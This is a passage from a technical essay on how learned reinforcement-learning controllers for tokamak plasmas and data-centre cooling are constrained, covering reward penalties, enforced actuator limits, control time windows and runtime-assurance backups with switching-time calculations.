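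At the end of the first demonstration, the policy returned the plasma to its original shape and reduced the current from 150 to 70 kA for a safe shutdown. The controlled shutdown therefore depended on the learned policy still being in control at that point.

### Were there limits during the shot?

Some conventional control systems limit coil currents at every step. *The FreeGSNKE Pulse Design Tool (FPDT)* (2026), which describes a framework for simulating tokamak scenarios and their controllers, gives a clear example. Its systems controller first limits the requested rate of change $r$ for each coil and then, optionally, the current $I$ itself:

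$$r' = \min\big(r_{\max}, \max(-r_{\max}, r)\big), \qquad I' = \min\big(I_{\text{up}}, \max(I_{\text{low}}, I + r'\,\Delta t)\big).$$

For example, a coil might carry 950 A, with an upper limit of 1,000 A and a maximum rate of change of 60 A per millisecond. If the controller requests a rise of 80 A over the next millisecond, the first formula reduces the rise to 60 A. That would bring the current to 1,010 A, so the second formula reduces the requested current to 1,000 A.

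These formulas apply to requested currents, whereas TCV's learned network outputs voltages. A similar check on TCV would have to predict how each voltage will affect the current. This is not very difficult, since the current can change little in 0.1 ms and a rule based on the measured current with a safety margin would probably be accurate enough. Deciding what to do when the rule applies is harder. Reducing the voltage on one coil changes the magnetic field, and the network's other 18 voltages are meant to work in combination with the original one, so protecting the coil this way could cause the plasma to be lost.

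Degrave and colleagues describe no such check on the network's commands. In Felici's outline of the deployment, TCV's surrounding software routes and calibrates signals and runs the conventional controller. The outline doesn't mention limits on the voltages either. *Overview of the TCV digital real-time plasma control system and its applications* (Pesamosca, Felici and Vu, 2024) explains that engineers program and test the control algorithms in Simulink, a simulation package, before software generates the real-time code. Simulink is a convenient place for engineers to add a limit and test it.

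TCV had other protection available. *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (2020) describes a supervisor for TCV that estimates how close the plasma is to a known disruption limit and switches between normal operation, recovery and a soft shutdown that cuts the heating power and gas supply in a controlled way. TCV also has a machine protection system with a disruption detector, which can disable hardware. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* describes a case in which the detector misidentified a rapid change in plasma current as a disruption, and its intervention caused a real one.

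The account by Degrave and colleagues does not connect either mechanism to their experiments. They are unlikely to have run an experimental controller with TCV's machine protection switched off, so the disruption detector, or an earlier version of it, may well have been active. Any such protection was part of the machine, separate from the limits in the learned controller's weights, and would have acted after something had already gone wrong.

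### How well the controller performed

In the first demonstration, Degrave and colleagues aimed to keep the plasma current within 5 kA of its target and the boundary within 2 cm. The policy raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it vertically by 10 cm and then formed an X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, letting heat flow out along separate legs. The other experiments produced shapes that physicists study for particular benefits. The errors in the table are root-mean-square values over each control period.

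| Experiment | Plasma current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| ITER-like shape with external heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a reversed D shape) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake (two X-points close together) | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

Every figure is within the original aim. The shape errors come from a reconstruction that is accurate only to about 1 cm, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.75 cm means little. In the snowflake experiment, the policy brought two X-points from 34 cm apart to 6.6 cm apart, with a position error of 3.7 cm.

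These results are impressive for a controller that had never run on the machine, but they measure accuracy. A safety assessment would need to show how close the coil currents came to their limits, how large the worst brief error was, and how many shots ended in a disruption. Degrave and colleagues give no disruption rate. They did test repeatability by running the same controller without heating before the heated experiment. It performed similarly in both shots up to the point where heating began in the second, but this is only one comparison.

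The most unusual experiment put two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel at once. The policy held both for the full 200 ms control period while raising the current in each. DeepMind says that nobody had done this on TCV before. The simulation was cruder than for the other experiments because it assumed the plasmas had no pressure. The starting conditions were also less certain, so the team varied the initial ohmic currents in training. They also disconnected the G coil because they judged its fast fields unnecessary, which removed one means of control that the policy could have misused.

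One policy was safer than its designers had asked for. When they specified only the plasma's position and current, it produced a plasma with low elongation, which has no vertical instability. The policy probably chose this shape because losing the plasma ends the run, a rounder plasma is harder to lose, and choosing one didn't reduce its reward in this task.

The agent chose stability only where the instructions left the choice open, so this does not show a general preference for safety. When the reward called for an elongation of 1.9, the agent produced a plasma that would be lost within milliseconds without constant correction. A different gap in the instructions might lead to harmful behaviour, as one did with the simulated chiller controller that switched its machines every five minutes to equalise their use.

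### More accuracy, and a disruption

Tracey and colleagues worked on accuracy and training time in their 2023 follow-up. They kept the same basic design, which introduces limits and targets through training.

The simplest change was a stricter reward. The original reward gave a full score when the plasma boundary was within 0.5 cm of its target, and 0.1 for an error of 5 cm. The new version gave a full score only for a perfect match, and 0.1 for an error of 2.5 cm. In simulations of the basic task of holding a plasma steady, this reduced the average shape error by 65%, from 0.57 to 0.20 cm.

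The improvement in simulation did not carry over to TCV. A policy trained with the stricter reward had an error of 0.86 cm there, compared with 0.70 cm for one trained with the original reward and the same updated software, and 1.21 cm for an older policy. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the resulting differences in coil currents and other quantities built up during the shot. If so, the policy that scored better in simulation was less robust to a change that training had nominally covered. Learned limits could weaken in the same way, and a simulation would not reveal it.

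The team also gave the policy a rough equivalent of the integral term in a PID controller. Since the network has no memory, they calculated the average error in plasma current since the handover,

$$\bar e_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i,$$

and supplied it as an extra input. In simulation this considerably reduced the persistent error in the current, at the price of a slightly larger shape error.

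To shorten training, Tracey and colleagues divided a one-second task into three parts and ran each part in a separate group of simulators, while other simulators ran the whole sequence. This cut the training needed to reach a comparable standard from about 40 hours to about 10. But each part starts with fresh coil currents, so an agent could learn to ramp the coils so aggressively that the currents would saturate in a full run. The researchers recognised this risk and relied on the full runs to correct it. They saw no sign of the problem in simulation or in a shot on TCV.

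They also tested in simulation how a policy handles targets it had not trained on. Moving the target shape down by 2 cm reduced the reward only from 98.5 to 97.3. A shift of 10 cm reduced it to 84.7 and one of 20 cm to 33.5, because the policy could no longer form the X-point. A trained policy is therefore reliable only near the targets it trained on, and anyone who changes them substantially should treat it as a new controller. Tracey and colleagues point out that simulating the new task first is an easy way to check whether the policy still works.

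The most informative experiment for safety was a second attempt at the snowflake. The policy trained first with the original reward, then with more emphasis on the position of the X-points. On TCV, it brought the X-points to within 6.7 cm of each other and reduced the position error to 1.74 cm, from 3.66 cm in the earlier experiment. The error in simulation was 0.27 cm.

The plasma disrupted 0.578 seconds after the handover. Tracey and colleagues write that the controller struggled to hold a consistent shape. The plasma's vertical oscillations increased, and its boundary switched back and forth between the two X-points until the controller lost control of the plasma. The improved error of 1.74 cm covers only the time before the disruption.

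Degrave and colleagues warned that their training does not rule out real disruptions. The snowflake shot shows that this holds even for a policy that tracks its targets more accurately than its predecessor. The oscillations grew before the plasma was lost, so a monitor might have given some warning. Tracey and colleagues do not describe such a monitor or say whether any backup tried to save the plasma.

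## How have other tokamaks limited learned controllers?

Most of the limits on the TCV network were only tendencies it had learned in training. Teams at three other tokamaks have since left more of the machine to conventional control, or put fixed limits on what the network can command. All of their controllers ran on real plasmas, although some of the published results come only from simulation.

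### A threshold on tearing risk at DIII-D

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for DIII-D to raise the plasma pressure while keeping the predicted risk of a tearing instability below a threshold. A tearing instability breaks the nested magnetic surfaces that hold heat in the plasma and is the leading cause of disruptions. In the kind of plasma planned for ITER, it often leads to a disruption before a controller can suppress it, so the controller has to prevent it. A power plant would need high pressure, but raising it tends to make tearing more likely.

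The risk estimate comes from a neural network that the group had developed earlier. It predicts two quantities 25 milliseconds after the controller acts: the normalised plasma pressure, $\beta_N$, and the likelihood of a tearing instability, $T$. The team used this network as the simulator for training, with the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k, \\ k - T & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

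The threshold $k$ was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7, with a separate controller for each value. If $k$ is 0.5 and the normalised pressure is 2, a predicted likelihood of 0.49 gives a reward of 2, while a likelihood of 0.51 gives −0.01. The agent therefore gains nothing by slightly exceeding the threshold to get slightly more pressure. Below the threshold, the reward at a given pressure is the same whether the likelihood is 0.05 or 0.45, so the agent has an incentive to run the plasma close to the threshold.

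The network controls only the total power of the neutral beams, which heat the plasma by firing fast atoms into it, and the plasma's triangularity, which measures how D-shaped its cross-section is. DIII-D's conventional control system turns the network's two commands into coil currents and power levels for eight beams, within constraints that the operators set. In these experiments, it also kept the edge safety factor near 3 and the beams' torque at or below 1 newton metre, to imitate ITER's conditions. The learned controller thus worked through conventional control loops, as BCOOLER did in its buildings.

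Seo and colleagues compared the learned controller with conventional feedback. When a conventional controller held $\beta_N$ at 2.3, a large tearing instability appeared at 2.6 seconds and the plasma disrupted at 3.1 seconds. With a more cautious target of 1.7, the plasma was stable. The learned controller with $k = 0.5$ kept the plasma stable until the planned end of the shot's steady phase, with better performance over time than the cautious run.

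The estimated tearing likelihood stayed just below 0.5 throughout that shot, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimate came from the same prediction network that had served as the training simulator. If the network underestimated the risk in some condition, the policy would have learned to steer the plasma into that condition, and the later estimate would still have been too low. The plasma's survival is better evidence, but it comes from only one shot.

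The most cautious controller, with $k = 0.2$, failed. It kept the estimated likelihood below 0.2 until 5 seconds, but a large instability appeared at 5.5 seconds. The prediction network could have forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption. The controller tried to reduce the beam power, but it was already at a preset minimum.

The minimum was there because too little heating can drop the plasma out of H-mode, a state in which it holds its heat well. But the team had not included the minimum in training, so the agent had never learned that it might be unable to lower the heating further. If the simulator had included it, the agent could have learned to change the plasma's shape earlier instead. The conflict led to the loss of the plasma, whereas BCOOLER's software returned no action when its constraints conflicted.

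With $k = 0.7$, the plasma also survived, but the estimated likelihood rose to about 0.7 after 3.5 seconds and stayed there. Seo and colleagues conclude that a moderate threshold works best. The evidence for any particular threshold is weak, because there is only one published shot for each value and the only failure was due to a separate limit.

### Choosing settings between shots, and checking the inputs

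Researchers can also try to avoid tearing by choosing better settings before a shot starts. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) describes a learned model that chose the aim of DIII-D's microwave heating for each shot. People have time to inspect each choice beforehand, but the model can't respond to anything that happens during the shot.

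The plasma avoided tearing in 4 of 8 shots. In 61 earlier shots with similar settings, 47 had tearing instabilities, so 23% avoided them. If each new shot had the same 23% chance, four or more of the eight would avoid tearing about 9% of the time, so the result is encouraging but could be luck.

A separate safeguard on DIII-D checks data before a learned model uses it. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes PACMAN, a common framework for running learned models and controllers on the machine. PACMAN checks, for example, whether the calculation of the plasma's shape converged, whether a temperature profile is above zero and whether the latest reading is too old. If an essential measurement is missing, the model does not run in that cycle. These checks catch broken data, but they will miss a slowly drifting sensor because its readings are still recent and plausible.

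PACMAN also sends its requests through lower-level software, which can reject them if, for instance, the total beam power requested exceeds the limits configured for the beams. This lets the engineers responsible for the beams keep their limits in one place, whatever controller an experimenter installs. The separation between controllers and lower-level software is a design principle that DIII-D does not enforce, and some of the machine's algorithms do not follow it.

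### A learned shape controller on DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used a learned controller for lower-level control on the same machine. Their network replaced DIII-D's standard shape control, including the real-time reconstruction of the plasma's boundary. It read the magnetic sensors and coil currents and sent a command to each of 18 shaping coils every 0.25 milliseconds. Each command was a number between −10 and +10 that set how much of the power supply's voltage reached the coil, so the network could never command more than the full supply voltage.

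DIII-D normally has a second, faster loop that corrects the plasma's vertical position 20,000 times a second. The team could leave this loop running alongside the network and add their commands together, and they did so in the first test. In the next shot, they let the learned controller run for 3 seconds instead of 0.5 and switched off the fast loop partway through. Control remained as good until the end of the shot. Keeping the conventional loop on for the first test was sensible because it reduced the risk.

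The agent trained in NSFsim, which simulates how heat spreads through the plasma and the magnetic forces. The team varied the starting temperatures and coil currents between runs, and ended a run if the plasma strayed more than 16 cm from its target shape or position. The reward measured errors in the boundary, the plasma's centre and the X-point. Unlike TCV's reward, it had no component for coil currents.

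In the 3-second shot, the heating was stronger than in the reference plasma. The network held the plasma's centre on target, but the outer boundary moved significantly closer to the vessel wall because the pressure was higher and the total coil currents were 15% too low. The boundary part of the reward used the average error around the plasma, which can hide a large error in one place. If a fifth of the boundary is off by 5 cm and the rest is exact, the average error is only 1 cm. A separate limit on the gap between the plasma and the wall would address the danger more directly.

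A second set of controllers, trained with more realistic temperature and density profiles, did better. They kept the shape error within 1.5 cm and the centre within 1 cm, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the centre or the X-point. The X-point's height was still often about 4 cm out. These error figures come from the last 100 milliseconds of learned control in each of 11 shots, so they exclude the disturbance just after the handover.

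DIII-D's coil wiring adds a practical hazard. Technicians can rearrange a patch panel to change which coils are connected and the direction of their currents, but each network works with only one arrangement. With the wrong arrangement, even a correct network would send its commands to the wrong circuits. Limits on command size would not catch this error, but a simple check before the shot would.

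Subbotin and colleagues suggest a stricter use of training limits in future power plants. Because designers choose the range of conditions used in training, they know where the controller should be reliable. A plant could treat anything outside that range as a failure and activate its protection systems. This seems right for a plant that runs the same few plasmas repeatedly, but it would suit an experimental machine less well. One DIII-D network trained on a weakly heated plasma still controlled a strongly heated one, though with larger errors, and this rule would have shut it down.

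### An enforced limit and a taught limit at HL-3

HL-3 is a tokamak at the Southwestern Institute of Physics in China. In *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to set the voltages of 17 of the machine's coils every millisecond. They set one limit on the network with a fixed rule and another with a penalty during training.

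The fixed rule limits how fast a voltage can change. If the previous command was $V_{t-1}$ and the network now requests $\tilde V_t$, the new command in volts is

$$V_t = V_{t-1} + \min\big(20,\, \max(-20,\, \tilde V_t - V_{t-1})\big).$$

The rule limits voltage changes to 20 V per command. If a coil is at 100 V and the network keeps outputting 180 V, the coil gets 120 V on the first command and reaches 180 V on the fourth. An error in the network's weights cannot make the voltage change faster, but the rule does not limit the voltage itself, which could rise by 200 V in 10 milliseconds.

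The other limit is that HL-3's power supplies allow each coil's current to cross zero only once. This is an observation constraint, because a current depends on the voltages over time and on the plasma. The team enforced it only through the reward, deducting one point during training for every coil whose current crossed zero more than once.

When the policy runs on the machine, it has little information to help it meet this constraint. Its 14 inputs are the plasma current, six measures of the plasma's shape and position, and a target for each. It doesn't receive the coil currents and its network has no memory, so it can't directly detect whether a coil current is near zero or has already crossed it. At best, it has learned to output voltages that avoided a second crossing in simulation. TCV's network, which learned to push coil currents through zero quickly, did receive those currents as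 inputs.

The penalty also depends on how accurate the simulator is. Wu and colleagues' simulator was a neural network fitted to 832 past discharges, all under conventional control. If it predicts a small positive current when the real current would be slightly negative, the agent receives no penalty for crossing zero.

The second limit would be harder to enforce than the first. Software could count the zero crossings in each measured current and block any voltage likely to cause another. But the coil's current would then have to stay near zero even if the plasma needed it to reverse, and the controller might lose control of the plasma. Training the policy to avoid that situation is worthwhile, provided something else protects the power supply if the policy fails to do so.

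An enforced limit can also be part of training. Wu and colleagues describe the 20 V rule as part of the definition of an action, so the agent presumably trained with it and could learn to begin a large change early. On DIII-D, by contrast, the agent first encountered the minimum beam power when it ran on the machine.

### Vertical control and coil limits at EXL-50U

The controller that Xing and colleagues tested on EXL-50U only keeps the plasma at the right height. It commands a single voltage, limited to ±180 V. It has control only during a preset time window, and the operational PID controller runs before and after. The machine's 38% disruption rate in a recent campaign is background to these tests and does not measure the learned policy's performance.

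The learned controller kept the plasma stable inside its window in more than ten discharges. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds of PID control with the first 100 milliseconds of learned control. The average error was typically 1 to 5 mm for both controllers, but the learned controller used a lower root-mean-square voltage in all seven. Using less voltage leaves more of the power supply's range free for a sudden disturbance, which is useful when the voltage has a hard limit.

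The comparison is reasonably fair because both controllers ran in the same discharge. But the PID controller always went first, so the learned controller took over a plasma that was already under control. The seven discharges are also a selection that the team calls representative.

In one published discharge, the window lasted 200 milliseconds. For the first half, the plasma stayed close to its target height. Then the operators' planned reduction of the plasma current began, and the height drifted and oscillated more and more. The same network was still controlling the plasma under the same voltage limit, but the plasma no longer matched the one in the training model. A voltage limit can't correct that mismatch, and Xing and colleagues conclude that the controller will need a more robust design or a way to update its model during the discharge.

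In a simulation of a reconstructed discharge that the agent had not trained on, it used a lower root-mean-square voltage than PID (24.4 V against 35.7 V) and settled sooner, but its time-weighted tracking error was about twice as large. Adding a correction for accumulated error reduced the tracking error to less than half of PID's, though it required a higher voltage than the agent used alone. The simulator included sensor noise and delay, but the hardware tests don't include an equivalent moving target.

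Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a companion project on EXL-50U in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*. They trained the network for a different task, controlling the plasma's current and position with the central solenoid and five pairs of other coils. A formula scales each command to the limits of its power supply. They left the fast vertical coils to the PID controller because the network was too slow for them.

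The learned controller ran for up to 650 milliseconds. Its average radial offset was 5 mm, compared with 16 mm in a similar discharge under PID control. The average error in plasma current was about 6 kA for both controllers, but the largest error was 32 kA for the learned controller and 19 kA for PID. The published text gives the reduction in squared radial error as 41%, but the accompanying table implies about 83%.

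The network also used the coils in an unexpected way. It relied heavily on one set for radial control and reduced the currents in another set, which normally provides most of the vertical positioning. Guo and colleagues warn that this could reduce the vertical stability margin in more demanding plasmas. Such a combination of voltages can be dangerous even if each is within its limit, because the PID controller has to keep the plasma vertically stable with whatever margin remains.

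The reward did not discourage this, because it was a simple average of three tracking scores, for plasma current, radial position and vertical position. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot strictly guarantee that the coils stay within their limits or the plasma within its operating boundaries, and that it needs a fallback PID controller and an interlock system to protect the device. They propose adding limits on the growth rate of vertical displacements and on the edge safety factor to later versions.

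The table in Xing and colleagues' survey of vertical control lists only conventional methods for two other tokamaks, EAST in China and MAST Upgrade in Britain. Researchers may still have tried learned control there, because the table also omits the learned controller on DIII-D, which the survey mentions in its text.

### Limiting the time in control

The magnetic controllers on all three machines ran for only part of a shot. The table compares the time limits with the other limits on each learned controller.

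| Experiment | Enforced during the shot | Taught in training | Learned control on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues, DIII-D | Minimum beam power; constraints on torque and edge safety factor | Predicted tearing likelihood below 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7 | One published shot per threshold |
| Subbotin and colleagues, DIII-D | Range of the power supplies | Shape and position within 16 cm of target | Up to 3 seconds, late in shots |
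| Wu and colleagues, HL-3 | Voltage change of at most 20 V per millisecond | One zero crossing per coil | Six shots, up to 400 milliseconds |
| Xing and colleagues, EXL-50U | Voltage within ±180 V | Height within 5 cm of the midplane | More than ten shots; 200 milliseconds in the published example |
| Guo and colleagues, EXL-50U | Voltage limits of the power supplies | Tracking accuracy only | More than ten shots, up to 650 milliseconds |

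A time window is easy to enforce and requires no forecast or understanding of the network. But it does little against fast failures, because a strongly elongated plasma can be lost within a few milliseconds and even the shortest HL-3 window was 100 milliseconds. A window is more useful against slow problems, such as a coil current that gradually approaches its limit.

Choosing when a learned controller takes over can also make a failure less harmful. On DIII-D, the controller could take over at the end of a shot, after other researchers had finished their experiment. On HL-3, it took over at 1.6 seconds, after the extra heating had ended. The HL-3 team chose this time to share shots with other experiments and to avoid a disturbance when the heating stopped. The delay probably also left less energy in the plasma to damage the vessel if a disruption occurred.

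Every window needs a safe way out as well as a safe way in. The HL-3 team blended the two controllers' commands at each end:

$$V = (1-w)\,V_{\text{old}} + w\,V_{\text{new}},$$

where $w$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. In the first campaign this took 10 milliseconds. The conventional controller then often failed to settle the voltage variations after it regained control, and the plasma disrupted. The first campaign had only three usable discharges, so "often" covers very few cases.

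In the second campaign, the team used the same network, lengthened the blend to 30 milliseconds and ran the learned controller for up to 400 milliseconds. None of the three usable discharges disrupted. The longer blend may have helped, but HL-3's new system for fast vertical control had also matured between the campaigns. The experiments can't separate the two effects.

A controller can therefore perform well throughout its window and still leave the plasma in a state that the next controller can't manage. Published accuracy figures can leave this out. On EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues exclude large vertical movements after the window from their assessment of the learned controller. That is fair for measuring tracking, since another controller was then in charge. A safety assessment should also include the period just after the window, because the learned controller set its starting conditions.

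The HL-3 team also tested what happens when no controller takes over. At the end of one window, they held all the coil voltages at their last values for 30 milliseconds, and the plasma's current and shape began to oscillate. Unlike a chiller, which can hold its last setpoint for minutes, a plasma needs another working controller almost at once.

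## When must a backup take over, and can it act in time?

A backup controller is only useful if it takes over while it can still recover the plant. Runtime assurance is the branch of control engineering that works out when that is. Its systems combine an untrusted controller, a monitor and a trusted backup. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) calls Simplex a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

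### A simple controller behind a complex one

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program they can't verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast program rearrange a list but not add, change or delete items, and a short check then tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list is always sorted correctly, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

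A control command is harder to check, because whether it is right depends on what the plant does next. Sha's solution is to judge the state that the command would lead to. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes this as a rule for the command that reaches the plant. In slightly simplified notation,

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } \phi(x, u_{\text{des}}) \in \mathcal{C}_S, \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

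Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the untrusted controller's command, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup's, and $\phi$ is the predicted next state. $\mathcal{C}_S$ is the safe set, the states from which the backup can keep the plant within its limits. A wasteful command passes if the backup could keep the plant within its limits afterwards.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years by 2008. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions in which the secondary one can stabilise it. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, Foo stresses that the reliability comes from having a simple, dependable core, not from having two different designs. By that reasoning,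 a neural network would be a poor backup for another neural network.

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the backup or the switching software. The backup must run on time. It must also work correctly under every fault the engineers assume could happen.

The backup in Google's cooling system can probably keep running if the learned controller fails, because the learned software runs in the cloud and the fallback rules run on site. Protecting the backup from sensor faults that affect the learned controller is difficult wherever both read the same sensors. A stuck thermometer that misleads the learned controller can also mislead the backup, and probably the monitor.

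The trusted controller may also be weak in the conditions where it has to take over. On EXL-50U, the PID controller typically holds a plasma to within millimetres when the plasma rests against a solid surface. But Xing and colleagues report that vertical oscillations of about 5 cm are common in plasmas with an X-point, so switching one of those plasmas back to PID control might not save it.

### Switching before the limit

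A plant can be within its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall, but braking cannot stop it in time. The safe set is therefore smaller than the set of states that obey the limits, and its size depends on what the backup can do.

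The backup has to take over early enough to allow for three delays: detecting the problem, transferring control and bringing the plant to a halt. If $d$ is the furthest the plant can move towards the limit during each one, the switching boundary is

$$x_{\text{switch}} = x_{\text{limit}} - (d_{\text{detect}} + d_{\text{transfer}} + d_{\text{recover}}).$$

Suppose the driver takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The car travels 22 metres before the brakes come on and another 125 metres before it stops, so the driver has to notice the wall from at least 147 metres away.

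Google's failover and BCOOLER's return to the SOO both begin after a limit is violated. They meet this condition only if the written limit is far enough below the temperature that causes harm.

If the boundary is too far inside the limit, the monitor switches to the backup unnecessarily, and the plant loses the performance that the learned controller was meant to provide.

### A few milliseconds for a plasma

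A vertical displacement that grows as $z_0 e^{\gamma t}$ takes a time

$$t = \frac{\ln(z_1/z_0)}{\gamma}$$

to grow from $z_0$ to $z_1$. From 1 mm to 5 cm, the distance at which EXL-50U's training runs ended, the logarithm is 3.9. For TCV's strongly elongated plasma, with $\gamma$ at 1,400 per second, that takes 2.8 milliseconds, or 28 control steps. The plasma in the first TCV demonstration reached a growth rate of 150 per second, which allows 26 milliseconds.

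These times depend on what the published growth rates mean. Degrave and colleagues give them in hertz and calculate them from a spectral decomposition of the simulator's linearised equations. $\gamma$ is most naturally read as the real part of the fastest-growing eigenvalue, as Xing and colleagues define it for EXL-50U. But hertz can also mean cycles per second, and Degrave and colleagues do not say which they mean. If the rates are in cycles per second, they must be multiplied by $2\pi$, and the 2.8 milliseconds would shrink to 0.44. That seems unlikely, because the displacement would then more than double between one command and the next.

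The backup also needs enough force to push the plasma back. In a simplified model with one coil that responds instantly,

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \gamma z - v,$$

where $v$ is the speed at which the coil pushes the plasma towards the midplane, up to a maximum of $v_{\max}$. Beyond a displacement of $v_{\max}/\gamma$, the plasma moves away faster than the coil can return it, and no controller can save it. With the same coil, this distance is about nine times smaller at 1,400 per second than at 150.

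Suppose the distance is 2 cm for the faster plasma. If detection and transfer take 0.5 milliseconds, the monitor must trigger the switch before the displacement reaches 1 cm. If they take 2 milliseconds, it must do so by 1.2 mm. The slower monitor would be of little use even with that cautious threshold, because the average error on EXL-50U was 1 to 5 mm under normal control, and the monitor would keep switching off a controller that was working well.

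This calculation assumes that the coil does nothing during the delay. A faulty controller could push the plasma the wrong way at full strength. Starting from a perfectly centred plasma, the displacement would then be $(v_{\max}/\gamma)(e^{\gamma t}-1)$, which passes the point of no return after

$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{\gamma}.$$

The strength of the coil cancels out. The time is 4.6 milliseconds at a growth rate of 150 per second and 0.5 milliseconds, or five control steps, at 1,400 per second. These figures are rough because real power supplies and the metal vessel slow both the bad push and the correction. They still show why a limit like HL-3's cap on voltage changes is useful, since it gives the monitor more time. But engineers would have to exempt the backup from the limit or accept a slower rescue.

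Checking for danger also takes computing time. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), the switching software for a wheeled robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. The average would fit into the 0.05 milliseconds that TCV allows for control calculations, but the learned policy has to run in that time too. The worst case is longer than the 2.8 milliseconds in which the plasma moves 5 cm. On the robot, the worst case was harmless because it took up less than 10% of the interval between commands.

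### Minutes for most server halls

When cooling fails, the temperature at first rises roughly in a straight line, so the switching condition is simpler:

$$T_{\text{switch}} = T_{\text{limit}} - r\,\tau,$$

where $r$ is the rate of warming and $\tau$ is the total time for detection, transfer and recovery. Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a white paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, put the maximum rate at 5 °C a minute or more. At that rate, with a limit of 32 °C, a response that takes two minutes has to begin at 22 °C, a normal temperature for a cold aisle.

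The temperature rise slows once walls, servers and pipes start to absorb heat. In a 2018 experiment, Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues stopped the fans of the cooling unit that supplied an enclosed aisle of 242 servers drawing 88 kW. With the aisle doors closed, sensors in the aisle took 20 to 40 minutes to reach 27 °C. The sensors at one server type reached 32 °C after 44 minutes, but those at the other two types had not reached it when the team restarted the fans.

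The servers' own sensors indicated much less time, reaching 27 °C in 6 to 9 minutes and 32 °C in 11 to 30 minutes. In one server model, hot air was leaking back inside the case and warming the sensor, and the processor temperatures agreed better with the aisle sensors. A monitor that relied on that model's sensors would switch to the backup early. A sensor that read too low would be more dangerous, because the margin would be used up without anyone noticing.

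| Event | Time available |
|---|---|
| TCV plasma growing at 1,400 per second, 1 mm to 5 cm | 2.8 milliseconds |
| TCV plasma growing at 150 per second, 1 mm to 5 cm | 26 milliseconds |
| Dense server hall with no airflow, to about 38 °C | About 30 seconds |
| Modelled 400 kW room with no cooling, until too hot everywhere | About 5 minutes |
| 88 kW enclosed aisle with no fans, to 32 °C | 11 to 44 minutes where it got that hot |

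The 30-second figure comes from Engineered Systems' *The heat is on but the CRACs are off*, and the five-minute one from Lin and colleagues' simulation. All the cooling figures describe a complete loss of cooling or airflow. The hall would heat more slowly if a learned controller used a setpoint a few degrees too warm.

The backup itself can be slow in a cooling plant. Lin and colleagues assume in one example that a chiller takes 12 minutes to restart after a power cut. The fans and pumps come back after one minute and circulate the cold water left in the pipes, but the room stays too hot until about 17 minutes after the cut. The fallback rules can immediately correct a chiller setpoint that a learned controller has made too warm, but a chiller that the controller has switched off needs time to restart. The number of running chillers should therefore have a stricter limit than their temperatures,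 as it had in BCOOLER.

### Can a person step in?

A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal. An instability growing at even 150 per second would push a TCV plasma into the wall well before then. Operators can refuse to start a shot or change the next one, but they can't stop a plasma that is already moving toward the wall.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which backup software, the trusted system, took over from a human pilot, the untrusted controller, with seconds to spare. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn in an F-16, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, ordered him by radio three times to recover. During the third call, the software automatically levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

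Human override is a real safeguard in a server hall that takes 20 minutes to overheat, because an operator can notice an alarm, read the sensors and restore the old rules. But someone must be present and do the right thing, and a response that might seem sensible can make the hall warm faster. When Tradat and colleagues opened the aisle doors with the fans stopped, the aisle reached 27 °C in 9 to 14 minutes instead of 20 to 40, because the servers drew in warm air from the room instead of cold air from under the floor.

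An outage at a Microsoft data centre in Sydney, which involved no reported learned controller, shows how an override can come too late. According to Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023), the mains voltage dipped at 08:41 on 30 August 2023, and two minutes later five chillers failed to restart. At 11:34, after several more attempts to restart them, staff decided to shut down the equipment in two halls.

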